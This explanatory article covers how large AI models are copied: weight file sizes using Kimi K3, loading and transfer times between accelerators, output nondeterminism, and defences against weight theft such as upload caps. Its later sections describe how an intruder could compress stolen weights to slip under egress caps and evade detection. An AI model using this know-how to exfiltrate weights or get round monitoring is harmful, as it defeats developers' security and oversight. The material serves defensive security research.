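# Duplicating a powerful AI system: how long it takes and what it needs

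## What has to be copied to get a second AI system?

Duplicating an AI system means making a second system that can do what the first one does. With today's systems, this mostly involves copying numbers. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a little code for calculating with them. Anyone with both can run the model. Someone who doesn't have the weights has to train new ones or train a different model to imitate the first, which usually takes much longer than copying a file.

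### Weights, checkpoints and instances

The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple units that pass signals to units in the next layer. A weight, here also called a parameter, is the strength of one of these connections. Training sets the weights. A training program repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators. These are chips made for AI calculation, such as GPUs, with fast memory attached. Post-training then refines the model with more specialised examples and rewards for good answers.

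Running the finished model on a new input is called inference, and it does not change the weights. An operator loads the weights into the memory of a group of accelerator chips, which can then serve many conversations at once. A copy of the weights running on one such group is called an instance. A company with many users runs many instances of the same weights, so starting another is routine.

Other writers use the word "instance" more loosely. *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from If Anyone Builds It, puts the number of GPT-5 instances running in August 2025 at around 200,000. That figure probably counts parallel streams of work, many of which would share one loaded set of weights, so the number of copies in the sense used here would be much lower.

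Developers save the weights to disk at intervals during training and again at the end. Each saved file, or set of files, is called a checkpoint. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, also counts weights from intermediate checkpoints and fine-tuned versions as model weights. One training run can therefore produce several different sets of weights that could be copied. A checkpoint from before post-training would yield a second system with the first one's broad knowledge but none of its later refinement.

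### How large is the file?

The developers of the leading closed models do not publish how large those models are. The Chinese company Moonshot AI does publish the size of its Kimi K3, which is the running example here. K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. Moonshot AI acknowledged in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (July 2026), that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but the gap was modest on many tests. On DeepSWE, a programming test, K3 scored 67.5, Claude Fable 5 scored 70.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.0. K3 is at least a fair guide to how much storage a powerful system needs, though any given closed model may be larger or smaller.

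Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters for the model, of which 104 billion are active for any one token (a word or a piece of a word). Only some are active because K3 uses a design called mixture of experts. Nearly every layer contains 896 separate blocks of weights, called "experts", and a small routing network picks 16 of them for each token. This reduces the calculation per token, but a copy must still include all the experts because the next token may use any of them.

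The size of a checkpoint follows from simple arithmetic:

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

At 16 bits per weight, a common format in training, K3 would fill 5.6 terabytes (TB). At 8 bits it would fill 2.8 TB, and at 4 bits 1.4 TB. Storing each weight with fewer bits is called quantization. It rounds the weights, so the model loses some accuracy.

Moonshot AI released K3 in a 4-bit format. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on the day of release that the download is 1.56 TB, rather than the 1.4 TB that 4 bits per weight would give. The model card's dimensions and a tally of the file's contents in VESSL's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8* explain the difference. Only the experts that the router chooses among are stored at 4 bits. They hold about 2.72 trillion weights, and the format adds a shared 8-bit scale factor for every 32 weights, so each weight takes 4.25 bits and the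 experts take up 1.45 TB. The rest of the network has roughly 55 billion weights, which would add 0.11 TB at the usual 16 bits each, bringing the total to 1.56 TB.

One user's copy of K3 on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the download, consists of 118 files. The weights are split into 96 numbered files, most of them about 17 gigabytes. The copy also includes a few short programs and settings files, and the largest program is under 23 kilobytes. The whole copy would fit on an ordinary two-terabyte drive.

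Moonshot AI trained K3 with rounded weights from the start of post-training, so the 4-bit version is the original and there is little question of quantization reducing its accuracy. But anyone who has the file can round it again, and VESSL, an AI infrastructure company, did so to suit a different kind of chip. Its version scored 92.9 on a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, compared with 93.5 for the original, and its results on three other tests were also within two standard errors of the published ones. Tests of this size could miss a loss of a few points. VESSL's version is not an exact copy, because its weights have different values, but few users could tell the two apart.

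### Why the same file runs on different machines

Digital computers from different makers perform nearly the same arithmetic, so the learned numbers are not tied to any particular machine. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a set of instructions for running the model with the open-source serving program vLLM, covers chips from NVIDIA and AMD and links to a converted version for Huawei's Ascend chips. Closed models can also run on different chips. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes serving Claude on three families of chips, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, with the aim of giving users answers of the same quality from each.

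Moving a finished model to another platform takes engineering work, but the model doesn't have to be retrained. Anthropic wrote that each platform needs its own optimizations, and that every infrastructure change needs careful validation across all of them. Willison found seven providers selling K3 on the day its weights came out, but Moonshot AI had been preparing the release with hosting companies beforehand.

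*If Anyone Builds It* points out that raising and educating a new human takes decades, whereas a company can copy a trained, "adult" AI at once and at minimal expense, onto as many computers as are available. The availability of computers is a serious constraint because they, unlike the file, are scarce.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, argued in 2022 that an artificial mind need not be copyable in this way, and coined the term "mortal computation" for the alternative. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes him as saying that the learned values in such a machine are useful only for one specific piece of hardware, and that the computation "dies with the hardware". He calls the knowledge in an ordinary computer "immortal" because the same weights can run on another machine after the first one is gone.

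Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, explained that digital computers need high power and precise manufacture to be interchangeable. A mortal machine that is analog, meaning it calculates with physical quantities such as voltages instead of exact digits, could use far less power by exploiting the quirks of its own components. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains why such a machine is hard to copy. Manufacturing leaves small differences between any two analog chips, and a network that learns on one chip adapts to its peculiarities, so the network's weights would be wrong for another chip. According to Hinton, the only way to pass the knowledge on is for a younger machine to mimic the older one's outputs, which he called "a slow and painful process".

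No powerful system known to the public exists only in analog hardware, without a file that can be copied. The evidence for this is indirect but fairly strong. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) surveyed earlier work and found that studies of large language models on analog hardware had used models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, about a thousandth of K3's size. Several of those studies adapted existing digital models to tolerate analog noise, so a copyable file existed first. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) proposes building a large model's weights permanently into an analog device. If such a device were built, a second copy would have to be manufactured, though the maker would presumably still have the design.

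### What the weights leave out

Someone who copies only K3's weights gets all of the model's learned ability but no record of what any particular instance has been doing. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes the model from the system around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system in which OpenAI combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat interface, web access and content filters. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, also has tools, a memory and the code that connects them to the model. Most systems also follow standing instructions from the operator, called the system prompt.

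These additions can change behaviour greatly. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) list system prompts, user prompts and accumulated memories, alongside training, among the sources of an agent's objectives. They imagine a household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen, each with its own tasks and memory. What has to be copied depends on the purpose of the second system. The weights and working software are enough to reproduce the first system's abilities, but continuing its work also requires its records.

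In an example from K3's model card, a user asks for three random numbers. The model lists five in its hidden reasoning and gives the user three. When the user asks what the other two were, the right answer exists only in the saved record of that reasoning. A fresh copy with identical weights, given only the visible conversation, would have to invent two numbers. Moonshot AI also warned that K3's output quality may become highly unstable if the surrounding software fails to pass earlier reasoning back to the model.

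Conversation records are easy to copy too. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) describes "branching", in which someone copies the inputs of one running conversation to start a second that continues from the same point. Even a conversation that fills K3's limit of about a million tokens is a few megabytes of text. It is less certain that the second system could use the same tools, because a tool may depend on an account or a password that its owner can cancel.

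A second system also needs serving software, the program that loads the weights and feeds them requests. This software is small and often public, but a mistake in it can make the second system work badly even if every weight was copied perfectly. For example, vLLM's instructions for K3 warn that one wrong setting on AMD chips can corrupt the output without producing an error message.

### Three routes to a second system

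From here on, "template" means whatever someone has stored of the first system that could be used to make a second. It may include the weights and the code that runs them, the recipe (the training code, data, settings and know-how needed to train the model again from scratch), or both. The possible ways to make a second system depend on which of these survive or which someone obtains.

| Route | Starts from | Also needs | Order of magnitude of the time |
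|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy: the same weights, running separately | Weights and the code to run them | Free accelerators for one more instance | Under a second to hours |
| Rebuilt system: new weights from the old recipe | Training code, data, settings and know-how | A large training cluster | Months |
| Imitation: a different model trained on the first one's answers | A collection of answers, or access to the first system | Another model to train, and accelerators to train it on | Less than a day to months |

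The times assume that the accelerators are already there and free. Where they are not, getting them can take longer than everything else.

The routes also differ in how much of the first system they reproduce. An exact copy has the same abilities and flaws, although its answers may be worded differently because operators usually let the software choose each word with some randomness. A rebuilt system would resemble the first, but its weights would not be identical. An imitation, made through distillation, picks up only what shows in the first system's answers, but making one does not require the owner's weights. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

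The public materials for K3 are incomplete. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) covers the weights, configuration files, inference and training code, and documentation. But NVIDIA (2026), which offers the model on its own site, lists the size of the training data and how Moonshot AI collected it as undisclosed. Anyone with suitable hardware can copy K3 exactly, but an outsider who wanted to rebuild it would first have to assemble trillions of words of training text and guess the mix of sources.

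## How long does it take to start another copy where the weights are already stored?

An operator with the checkpoint on disk and idle accelerators in the same data centre can usually have another exact copy running within minutes. Preparation can reduce this to seconds for small models, and a very large model's weights can move from one set of chips to another in about a third of a second. But most published times cover only part of the process, so it matters where each measurement starts and stops.

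### The steps of an ordinary start-up

In *InstantInfer*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) timed how long several popular models took to start on standard software. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters took around 50 seconds, those with about 70 billion took around 160, and those with more than 400 billion took around 300.

The serving program first imports large software libraries, creates a process for each accelerator and opens connections between them. It then reads the checkpoint from disk into the server's main memory and copies the weights into the accelerators' memory. A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so the program splits it across several. Each accelerator may get a slice of every large block of weights or, in a mixture-of-experts model like K3, some of the experts.

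Once the weights are in place, the program compiles the model's code into instructions for the particular chip. It runs the model once on dummy input to see how much memory a calculation needs, then reserves most of the remaining memory for conversations in progress before it accepts any requests. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, a model that was ready took between 0.08 and 0.81 seconds to produce its first token, so nearly all of the wait was start-up. For one 30-billion-parameter model, vLLM spent 26 seconds starting itself, 58 seconds on the weights and 23 seconds on the final preparations.

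For small models, loading the weights can be a minor part of the delay. In *Breaking the Ice*, Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026) studied vLLM's start-up with 22 models of up to 32 billion parameters. A 3-billion-parameter model took 20.3 seconds to start, and loading weights accounted for about 7–10% of start-up time in their measurements. Most of the rest was work that the server's ordinary processor did largely one task after another, so a much faster accelerator made almost no difference.

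Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar share, 5–11%, but much longer times of 57 to 85 seconds for models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters (*Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*). One likely reason is that they used servers that had never run the model, whereas Kabakibo and colleagues already had the checkpoint in main memory and reused compiled code from an earlier run.

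These percentages don't apply to the largest models, because loading time grows with file size and much of the other start-up work does not. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters and an 805 GB checkpoint. Two existing loading programs took 73 and 117 seconds to load it from disk. FlashBoot's own system spent about 60 seconds reading the disk, and at that rate K3's 1.56 TB would take nearly two minutes to read. The complete start-up takes longer. NVIDIA's *ModelExpress* reports 8 minutes for the same DeepSeek model on a server with eight accelerators, before any of NVIDIA's improvements.

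### Why loading is slower than the hardware allows

Zhu and colleagues split DeepSeek-V4-Pro across four accelerators, with 217 GB on each. (Four times 217 GB is more than 805 GB, partly because every chip gets its own copy of some of the weights.) They measured 185 GB per second on the link from main memory to each chip. Once the file is in main memory, the time to fill a chip should therefore be:

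217 GB ÷ 185 GB/s ≈ 1.2 seconds

The four chips fill at the same time, so this is also the time for the whole model. The existing loaders took 45 to 67 seconds for the same step, leaving the link idle more than 97% of the time.

The delay comes from moving the weights in small pieces. A mixture-of-experts checkpoint contains tens of thousands of blocks of numbers, and an ordinary loader handles each one individually. On the faster link between machines, Zhu and colleagues measured 47 GB per second for a transfer of 1 MB and about 826 GB per second for transfers above 2 GB. Their system, FlashBoot, avoids this by arranging each chip's weights in advance as one continuous block, in exactly the order the chip will use, which brought loading time to 2.1 seconds.

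That figure leaves out the 60 seconds of disk reading, which a background program does while the serving software starts. Servers that need the same model can also share the reading. When eight servers each read an eighth of the file and passed it to the others, the disk time fell to 5.7 seconds.

### Sending weights from machines that already hold them

An operator can skip the disk if another machine already has the weights in memory. AI developers have a strong reason to make copying between machines fast. In reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards good answers, one group of accelerators adjusts the weights while another runs the model to produce the answers. The second group needs the new weights repeatedly, and expensive chips may sit idle during each transfer.

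Several teams have tested such transfers with Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot AI model with one trillion parameters. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (April 2026) describes a change to the open-source serving program SGLang that reduced the transfer time from 53 seconds to 7.2. Previously, a few training machines broadcast the weights to all the serving chips, although each chip keeps only its own part. Now all the training machines send weights, and each serving chip receives only the part it needs. The new method needs an extra 32 GB of main memory for each training process.

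Moonshot AI's own tool updates K2 across thousands of accelerators in about 20 seconds, according to PyPI's *Checkpoint Engine* page. In *fabric-lib*, Licker, Hu and colleagues at the AI search company Perplexity report the fastest result, 1.3 seconds for models of this size. An earlier version of the paper, *fabric-lib* (2025), explains that a control program works out once, at the start, which training chip will send which weights to which serving chip. The training chips then write directly into the serving chips' memory, using all the network cards in the cluster at once. LMSYS considers its own method slower but much easier to use with different models.

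In *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*, Hao, Hegde and colleagues moved K2 at 16 bits per weight in 7.5 seconds. Each of their four serving instances had to receive 2 TB through four machines, and each machine could take in 400 GB per second. They calculated that this would take at least 1.25 seconds or so (2,000 GB ÷ 1,600 GB per second). Their system was slower mainly because it handled the model one section at a time to avoid running out of memory.

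| Transfer of Kimi K2 | Sending side | Receiving side | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, broadcast | 256 training accelerators | 256 serving accelerators | 53 s |
| LMSYS, direct | 256 training accelerators | 256 serving accelerators | 7.2 s |
| Moonshot AI's tool, broadcast | Main memory of the serving machines | 256 accelerators, forming 16 instances | 16 s |
| Perplexity, direct | 256 training accelerators | 128 serving accelerators | 1.3 s |
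| Hao and colleagues, direct | 256 training accelerators | 128 accelerators, forming 4 instances | 7.5 s |

The times in the table are all for replacing weights in serving software that is already running, so they exclude start-up time. This suggests a quick way to make many copies. A company already running an older version of a model can load a newer version with the same structure into the same instances, because the compiled code and memory layout stay the same. A whole fleet could then switch to the new weights in well under a minute. The new copies would replace the old ones, so the company would need no extra accelerators.

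Moonshot AI's tool also has a mode for adding instances. A new instance copies the weights from the main memory of existing ones, which keep answering users. On a cluster of 256 accelerators, updating up to 16 of them this way took about 17 seconds.

### Filling eight copies at once

Zhu and colleagues also used FlashBoot to make eight new instances of DeepSeek-V4-Pro from one already running on four accelerators. Their machines were in a single NVIDIA rack, in which up to 72 accelerators share a very fast internal network.

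If all eight copies read from the source at the same time, in a star arrangement, each gets about 104 GB per second, because each source chip can send only about 838 GB per second in total. At that speed, 217 GB takes about 2.1 seconds to transfer, and every additional copy slows the others.

FlashBoot instead uses a chain, in which the first copy reads from the source, the second reads from the first, and so on. No copy has to wait for the previous one to finish, because the weights travel in 809 chunks of about 268 MB, and a machine can pass on one chunk while it receives the next. Each link has only one reader and runs at close to full speed. Zhu and colleagues measured about 715 GB per second for each copy, which gives a transfer time of 0.30 seconds.

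A short calculation explains why the length of the chain hardly matters. Suppose that each chunk takes a time *t* to cross one link, and that there are *C* chunks and *N* copies. The last chunk reaches the first copy after *C* × *t* and then has *N* − 1 more links to cross:

time for the whole chain = (*C* + *N* − 1) × *t*

With 809 chunks, the chain takes 809*t* to make one copy and 816*t* to make eight, less than 1% more. The star would take roughly 8 × 809*t* to make eight. In practice the chain was slightly slower than the formula predicts, because speed fell by about 4% from the first copy to the last. Longer chains should still work well, but the experiment stopped at eight copies.

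All eight copies had their weights in about 0.32 seconds, including about 10 milliseconds to connect the machines. Zhu and colleagues compare this with 87 seconds for Tensor R-Fork, a method for SGLang that LMSYS (2025) had introduced to cut another large model's loading time to seconds. The 87 seconds is calculated from eight copies made one after another at 10.9 seconds each. Most of the 10.9 seconds is spent setting up a communication group among the chips, which FlashBoot doesn't need. FlashBoot is therefore 270 times faster mostly because it removes this set-up work and copies in parallel, while the weights themselves move only slightly faster.

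The 0.32 seconds also depends on the rack's special network. FlashBoot's method of copying between machines does not yet work on the more common clusters that connect servers with ordinary high-speed network cards.

### Loaded is not the same as ready

The 0.32-second and 87-second figures don't include starting the serving software. NVIDIA measured a complete start of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the weights coming from a running instance. The new instance received the weights and already compiled code in less than 10 seconds, but wasn't ready for requests until 1 minute 44 seconds after launch, down from 8 minutes. Even an instant transfer would leave a start time of more than a minute and a half.

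Much of the remaining work gives the same result every time, so an operator can do it once and keep the result. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Kim and colleagues found that reusing 34 MB of compiled code shortened start-up by 27 seconds, and reusing a 748-byte record of the model's structure shortened it by another 10. They also kept processes on standby that had already finished every step that doesn't depend on the model. In a test with two servers and a simulated pool of shared memory, these measures together reduced start-up from 57–85 seconds to 11–21.

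A template for fast duplication would therefore include these small files as well as the weights. The files are less portable than the weights because compiled code works only with the same model, software and type of chip. NVIDIA's system checks that all three match before it reuses anything.

### Checking that a copy is exact

The usual way to check a copied file is with a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from the file's contents. Changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different string. The download page for Moonshot AI's transfer tool, for example, lists a 64-character hash for each file, calculated with a formula called SHA-256. Someone who copies a checkpoint can calculate the hashes of each original file and its copy and compare them.

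Weights in an accelerator's memory are harder to check against the file. Hao and colleagues explain that vLLM merges some blocks of weights as it loads them, slices others and changes their layout. It may also quantize them. The bytes in memory can therefore differ from those on disk even when nothing has gone wrong. Comparing two instances that use the same layout is simpler. Zhu and colleagues did this after their chain transfer and found that all eight copies matched the source byte for byte.

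### Why exact copies can still answer differently

Two exact copies often give different answers to the same question, as does one copy asked twice. The main reason is sampling, which is the randomness that operators usually allow in the choice of each token. Setting the "temperature" to zero turns sampling off, so the software always picks the most probable token. The answers usually still differ at this setting, although in principle they should be identical.

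The AI company Thinking Machines gave a model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, September 2025). All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

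The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's calculations contain enormous numbers of additions, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change is enough to switch which one ranks higher. If the model then picks a different token, it generates every later token from different text.

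Thinking Machines traced the changes in order to batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the group affects how the chip divides up its additions, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. When the company replaced the relevant calculations with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new versions were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

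Different hardware has a similar effect. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same weights at temperature zero on two types of accelerator, with different numbers of chips and different batch sizes. Across the 12 set-ups, one small reasoning model's score on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or about three of the competition's 30 problems, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all of the variation. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, got bit-for-bit identical results from three generations of NVIDIA chips, though only for the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation.

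None of this makes one copy systematically better than another. The original's answers vary in the same way when its load changes, so someone testing a copy should compare average scores over many runs, not single answers.

Instructions and memory can cause larger and more lasting differences. Even a trivial change to the instructions can alter the output. One model that Cooper and colleagues tested receives the current date in its system prompt. When their tests ran over two days, up to 37.6% of the prompts gave different outputs on different chips, although the outputs would have matched if the date had stayed the same. In normal use, the copies' inputs differ by much more than a date, because each copy has its own conversations and saved notes. Comparing hashes of the weights would not reveal these differences, because the weights remain identical.

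## How long does it take to move the weights to another site?

Inside a data centre, weights travel over internal networks that can carry hundreds of gigabytes per second. The lines between sites are usually much slower. The transfer time is the size of the file divided by the rate at which it travels:

time = size ÷ rate

At eight bits to the byte, K3's 1.56 TB is 12,480 gigabits. At 1 gigabit per second, which some home connections reach, the transfer takes about 3.5 hours. It takes 21 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 2 minutes at 100.

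These times assume that nothing else is using the line and that the disks at both ends can keep up. Zhu and colleagues' servers read a checkpoint at about 13 GB per second, or just over 100 gigabits per second. A faster line would help only if several machines each read part of it.

The alternative is to carry the weights on a portable drive. At 1 GB per second, the drive takes 26 minutes to fill and another 26 to read at the other end, so this is faster than a 1-gigabit line if the journey takes less than about two and a half hours. For a single model, the line is faster than a long flight, but a traveler can carry ten models on several drives without adding to the flight time.

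An owner can usually move the weights to another site within a day. The same calculation applies to a thief, so some proposals for preventing weight theft aim to make the transfer rate much lower.

### Why a large file is easier to guard

Model weights take up far more space than most of what a company wants to keep secret, such as emails and source code. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt proposed using this difference by capping the total amount of data that can leave the servers holding the model. Even an intruder who controlled all of those servers could then get the weights out only slowly, and the developer would have time to notice and cut the connection.

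With a cap of 100 GB a day, for example, K3's weights would take:

1,560 GB ÷ 100 GB per day ≈ 16 days

That cap averages about 9 megabits per second, less than many home connections. Greenblatt thinks a cap would be relatively easy to enforce, because counting the data on a cable is much simpler than securing all the software on the servers. He suggests putting several independent counters on each outgoing cable and using cables that physically cannot carry more than a set rate.

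The cap would also slow the owner's copying. A developer who wanted a second copy at another site would have to wait 16 days, lift the cap or carry the weights there on a drive. Greenblatt suggests carrying them by hand from the data centre that trains the model to the one that serves it.

### How low can the cap go?

The cap on outgoing data must be high enough for the servers to send customers their answers. Customers' questions and documents don't count towards it because they are incoming. The model's hidden reasoning can usually stay inside, as can rejected drafts if the model writes several answers and picks one. A text service therefore needs to send out only the final answers and a little maintenance traffic.

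Images, audio and video take much more data than text. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates a typical user's daily traffic at about 30 kilobytes for ten pages of text, 1.5 megabytes for one image, 29 megabytes for half an hour of speech and more than a gigabyte for half an hour of video. A cap on outgoing data that is barely enough for a text service would make a video service impossible.

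Greenblatt expected the traffic from a developer's best model to be fairly small compared with the size of the model itself. He started from the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule of thumb that a training budget is best used with about 20 tokens of training text per weight. A developer that expected its best model to generate vastly more tokens than it was trained on would do better to spend more on training. He therefore guessed that the model would generate at most ten or a hundred times as many tokens as it was trained on, and possibly far fewer.

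For a future GPT-6, he assumed that the weights would take up 100 TB and that the model would produce 800 trillion tokens, enough for a short book for everyone on Earth. At 2 bytes per token, that output is 1,600 TB, or 16 times the size of the weights. If the developer could compress the text to 0.1 bits per token, it would take up only 10 TB. An intruder who used that entire allowance over the model's working life would get a tenth of the weights.

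More recent estimates are much less favourable. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell et al., 2026) estimates that OpenAI outputs about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is about 1 TB in size. A cap just above normal traffic would then protect the weights for about one day. Both numbers are rough, and the first is extrapolated from the traffic of OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. A reader using other public figures estimated 1–10 TB of output per data centre per day and 1–10 TB per model, which is about the same ratio.

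One day is the worst case, however. An intruder who used the whole allowance would leave no room for customers' answers, and the company would soon notice. If only a tenth of a 1 TB daily cap were usable, K3's weights would again take 16 days to move. The usable share depends partly on how far above average traffic the developer sets the cap to allow for busy hours.

Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that an upload cap could cheaply guarantee that nobody gets the weights out without breaching a data centre's physical security. He gave about a 60% chance to the weaker claim that limiting uploads and compressing the text would be a useful line of defence. These are informed guesses, since he is not a security expert and no expert had reviewed the post.

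### What a cap does not stop

A cap on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. Greenblatt would add thick walls, a single entrance and searches of everyone who leaves, and would count it as a success if thieves had to resort to physical methods. His plan also assumes that the weights are only in well-guarded buildings. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of an industry group on data-centre security, said that the weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines and laptops.

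The number of sites that hold the weights also matters. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, infers from the regions where Amazon sells access to Claude that the model's weights are in many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each data centre has its own staff and outgoing lines, so a developer would have to add up the traffic from all of them. Ten sites that each send 100 GB a day send 1 TB in total.

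An intruder who controls the servers could run the model there without taking the weights. Greenblatt considers this less bad than theft but still capable of causing huge problems. A cap on outgoing data also does little to protect training secrets, because a valuable one may be only a couple of lines of code, as Thiergart noted.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* (May 2025) announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave a secure environment. The company expected the limits eventually to become low enough to make it very difficult to remove the weights before anyone noticed, so they were presumably still higher than that in May 2025. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists the controls again, as a way to make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. Neither document gives the maximum rate.

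The limits were still on Anthropic's list of ten security controls in August, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell how well the limits work. Anthropic intends the controls to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies. It says it cannot yet reliably stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, and that no other leading developer can either.

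### Making the weights smaller

A cap limits the number of bytes that can be sent, so compressing the weights shortens the transfer. Ordinary quantization has to produce a model that works well without further training, but a thief could accept a badly damaged model if some retraining would repair it. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller the file could be in that case.

Brown and colleagues reduced Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. They then retrained it on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the 7 trillion in its original training. It scored 54.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5 before compression. Random weights given the same retraining scored 25.6, about what guessing would score, so the ability must have come from the compressed weights. They call this 16-fold compression, although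 16 ÷ 1.15 is about 14.

The loss of quality was larger than the MMLU score suggests. The model's error in predicting ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69 on a logarithmic scale, so the probability it gave to the correct next token typically fell by about a third. At 2.03 bits per weight, an eightfold reduction, the error was only 3.33.

A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did worse. Its MMLU score fell from 70.5 to 61.2 at 2.26 bits per weight and to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits, where it kept roughly half of its original lead over guessing. But it was retrained on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as the smaller model, so it's unclear whether it was harder to compress or just needed more retraining.

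Brown and colleagues also suggest that compression of 100-fold or more may be possible, but their evidence for this is much thinner. For Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, they measured only how far the compressed weights differed from the originals. The difference stayed very small down to 0.1 bits per weight, which is 160-fold compression. They did not have the resources for a full evaluation, so it is unknown how well the restored model would answer questions. Larger models tended to compress with less error, which is a reason to take the possibility seriously. However, K3 is 400 times the size of the largest model whose MMLU score they measured after compression.

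K3 would also shrink less, because Moonshot AI already stores most of its weights at about 4 bits. At 1.15 bits per weight, the file would be about 400 GB, a quarter of its current size, and would take 4 days to move instead of 16 under the 100 GB daily cap. At 0.1 bits, it would be 35 GB and take about 8 hours. These figures are calculations, not test results. The restored model would not be an exact copy, and retraining a model of this size takes much more hardware than running it.

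Faster removal also leaves less time for detection. Brown and colleagues assume that the developer has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the intruder on any day, so the chance of remaining undetected for *T* days is:

(1 − *p*)^*T*

One estimate assumes a 3.6 TB model and a 0.1% chance of detection each day. It also assumes that at most about 0.6 GB a day could leave a text-only service unnoticed. Moving the full file would then take 6,000 days, with a 0.2% chance of success. Compressing it 32-fold would reduce the time to 188 days and raise the chance of success to 83%. The 0.1% figure is a guess, and the estimate leaves out the added risk of being detected while compressing the file on the developer's own machines.

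Brown and colleagues also tried several defences. Training a model so that its weights were harder to compress increased the compressed size by only 3–10%. A more promising method was a watermark, a small pattern of changes to the weights that records when and where a particular copy was held. Adding it to one layer took 0.1 seconds on a single accelerator, and all 128 bits of the record were still readable after the model was fine-tuned on 1.2 million tokens. That fine-tuning was light, about a thousandth of the retraining in their main compression experiment, and they did not test deliberate removal of the watermark. A watermark could help a developer trace a stolen copy, but it would not delay the theft.

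### Making the text smaller

Developers can use compression too. If customers' answers take up less space, the developer can lower the cap without turning anyone away. Greenblatt suggested keeping a weaker model, one whose theft would matter less, on both sides of the capped line. The weaker model predicts each token of the answer, and the servers send only the information needed to correct its predictions. With a method called arithmetic coding, a token to which the weaker model gave probability *q* costs about:

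−log₂(*q*) bits

A token takes about 0.015 bits to encode if the weaker model gave it a 99% probability, and one bit if the model gave it 50%. Much of ordinary prose is easy to predict, so the total can be small. In an early experiment with small models, Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token, but Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits was unlikely without further measures.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the idea on real conversations between users and chatbots. A 7-billion-parameter model compressed the text to 18% of its original size. Adding small add-ons trained on particular subjects, such as medicine or mathematics, brought this down to 9%. They estimate that the first reduction would extend the one day of protection to 5 days, and the second would extend it to 10.

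Asking the large model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible would roughly double the time to 20 days, but customers would no longer get the original wording. This estimate is based on mathematics and programming problems and may not hold for other kinds of text.

The most extreme method is based on the game Twenty Questions. A small model attempts a problem and then asks the large one ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. The secure servers can run a copy of the small model to work out its questions, so only the answers, at one bit each, have to cross the capped line. The method closed 23–72% of the gap between the two models on easier sets of problems and 7–38% on harder ones. If it always worked, it would give 250 days of protection, but Rinberg and colleagues say it is not ready for use.

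Tenfold compression would reduce 1 TB of text a day to 100 GB, the cap in the earlier example. The table combines this with the possible sizes of K3.

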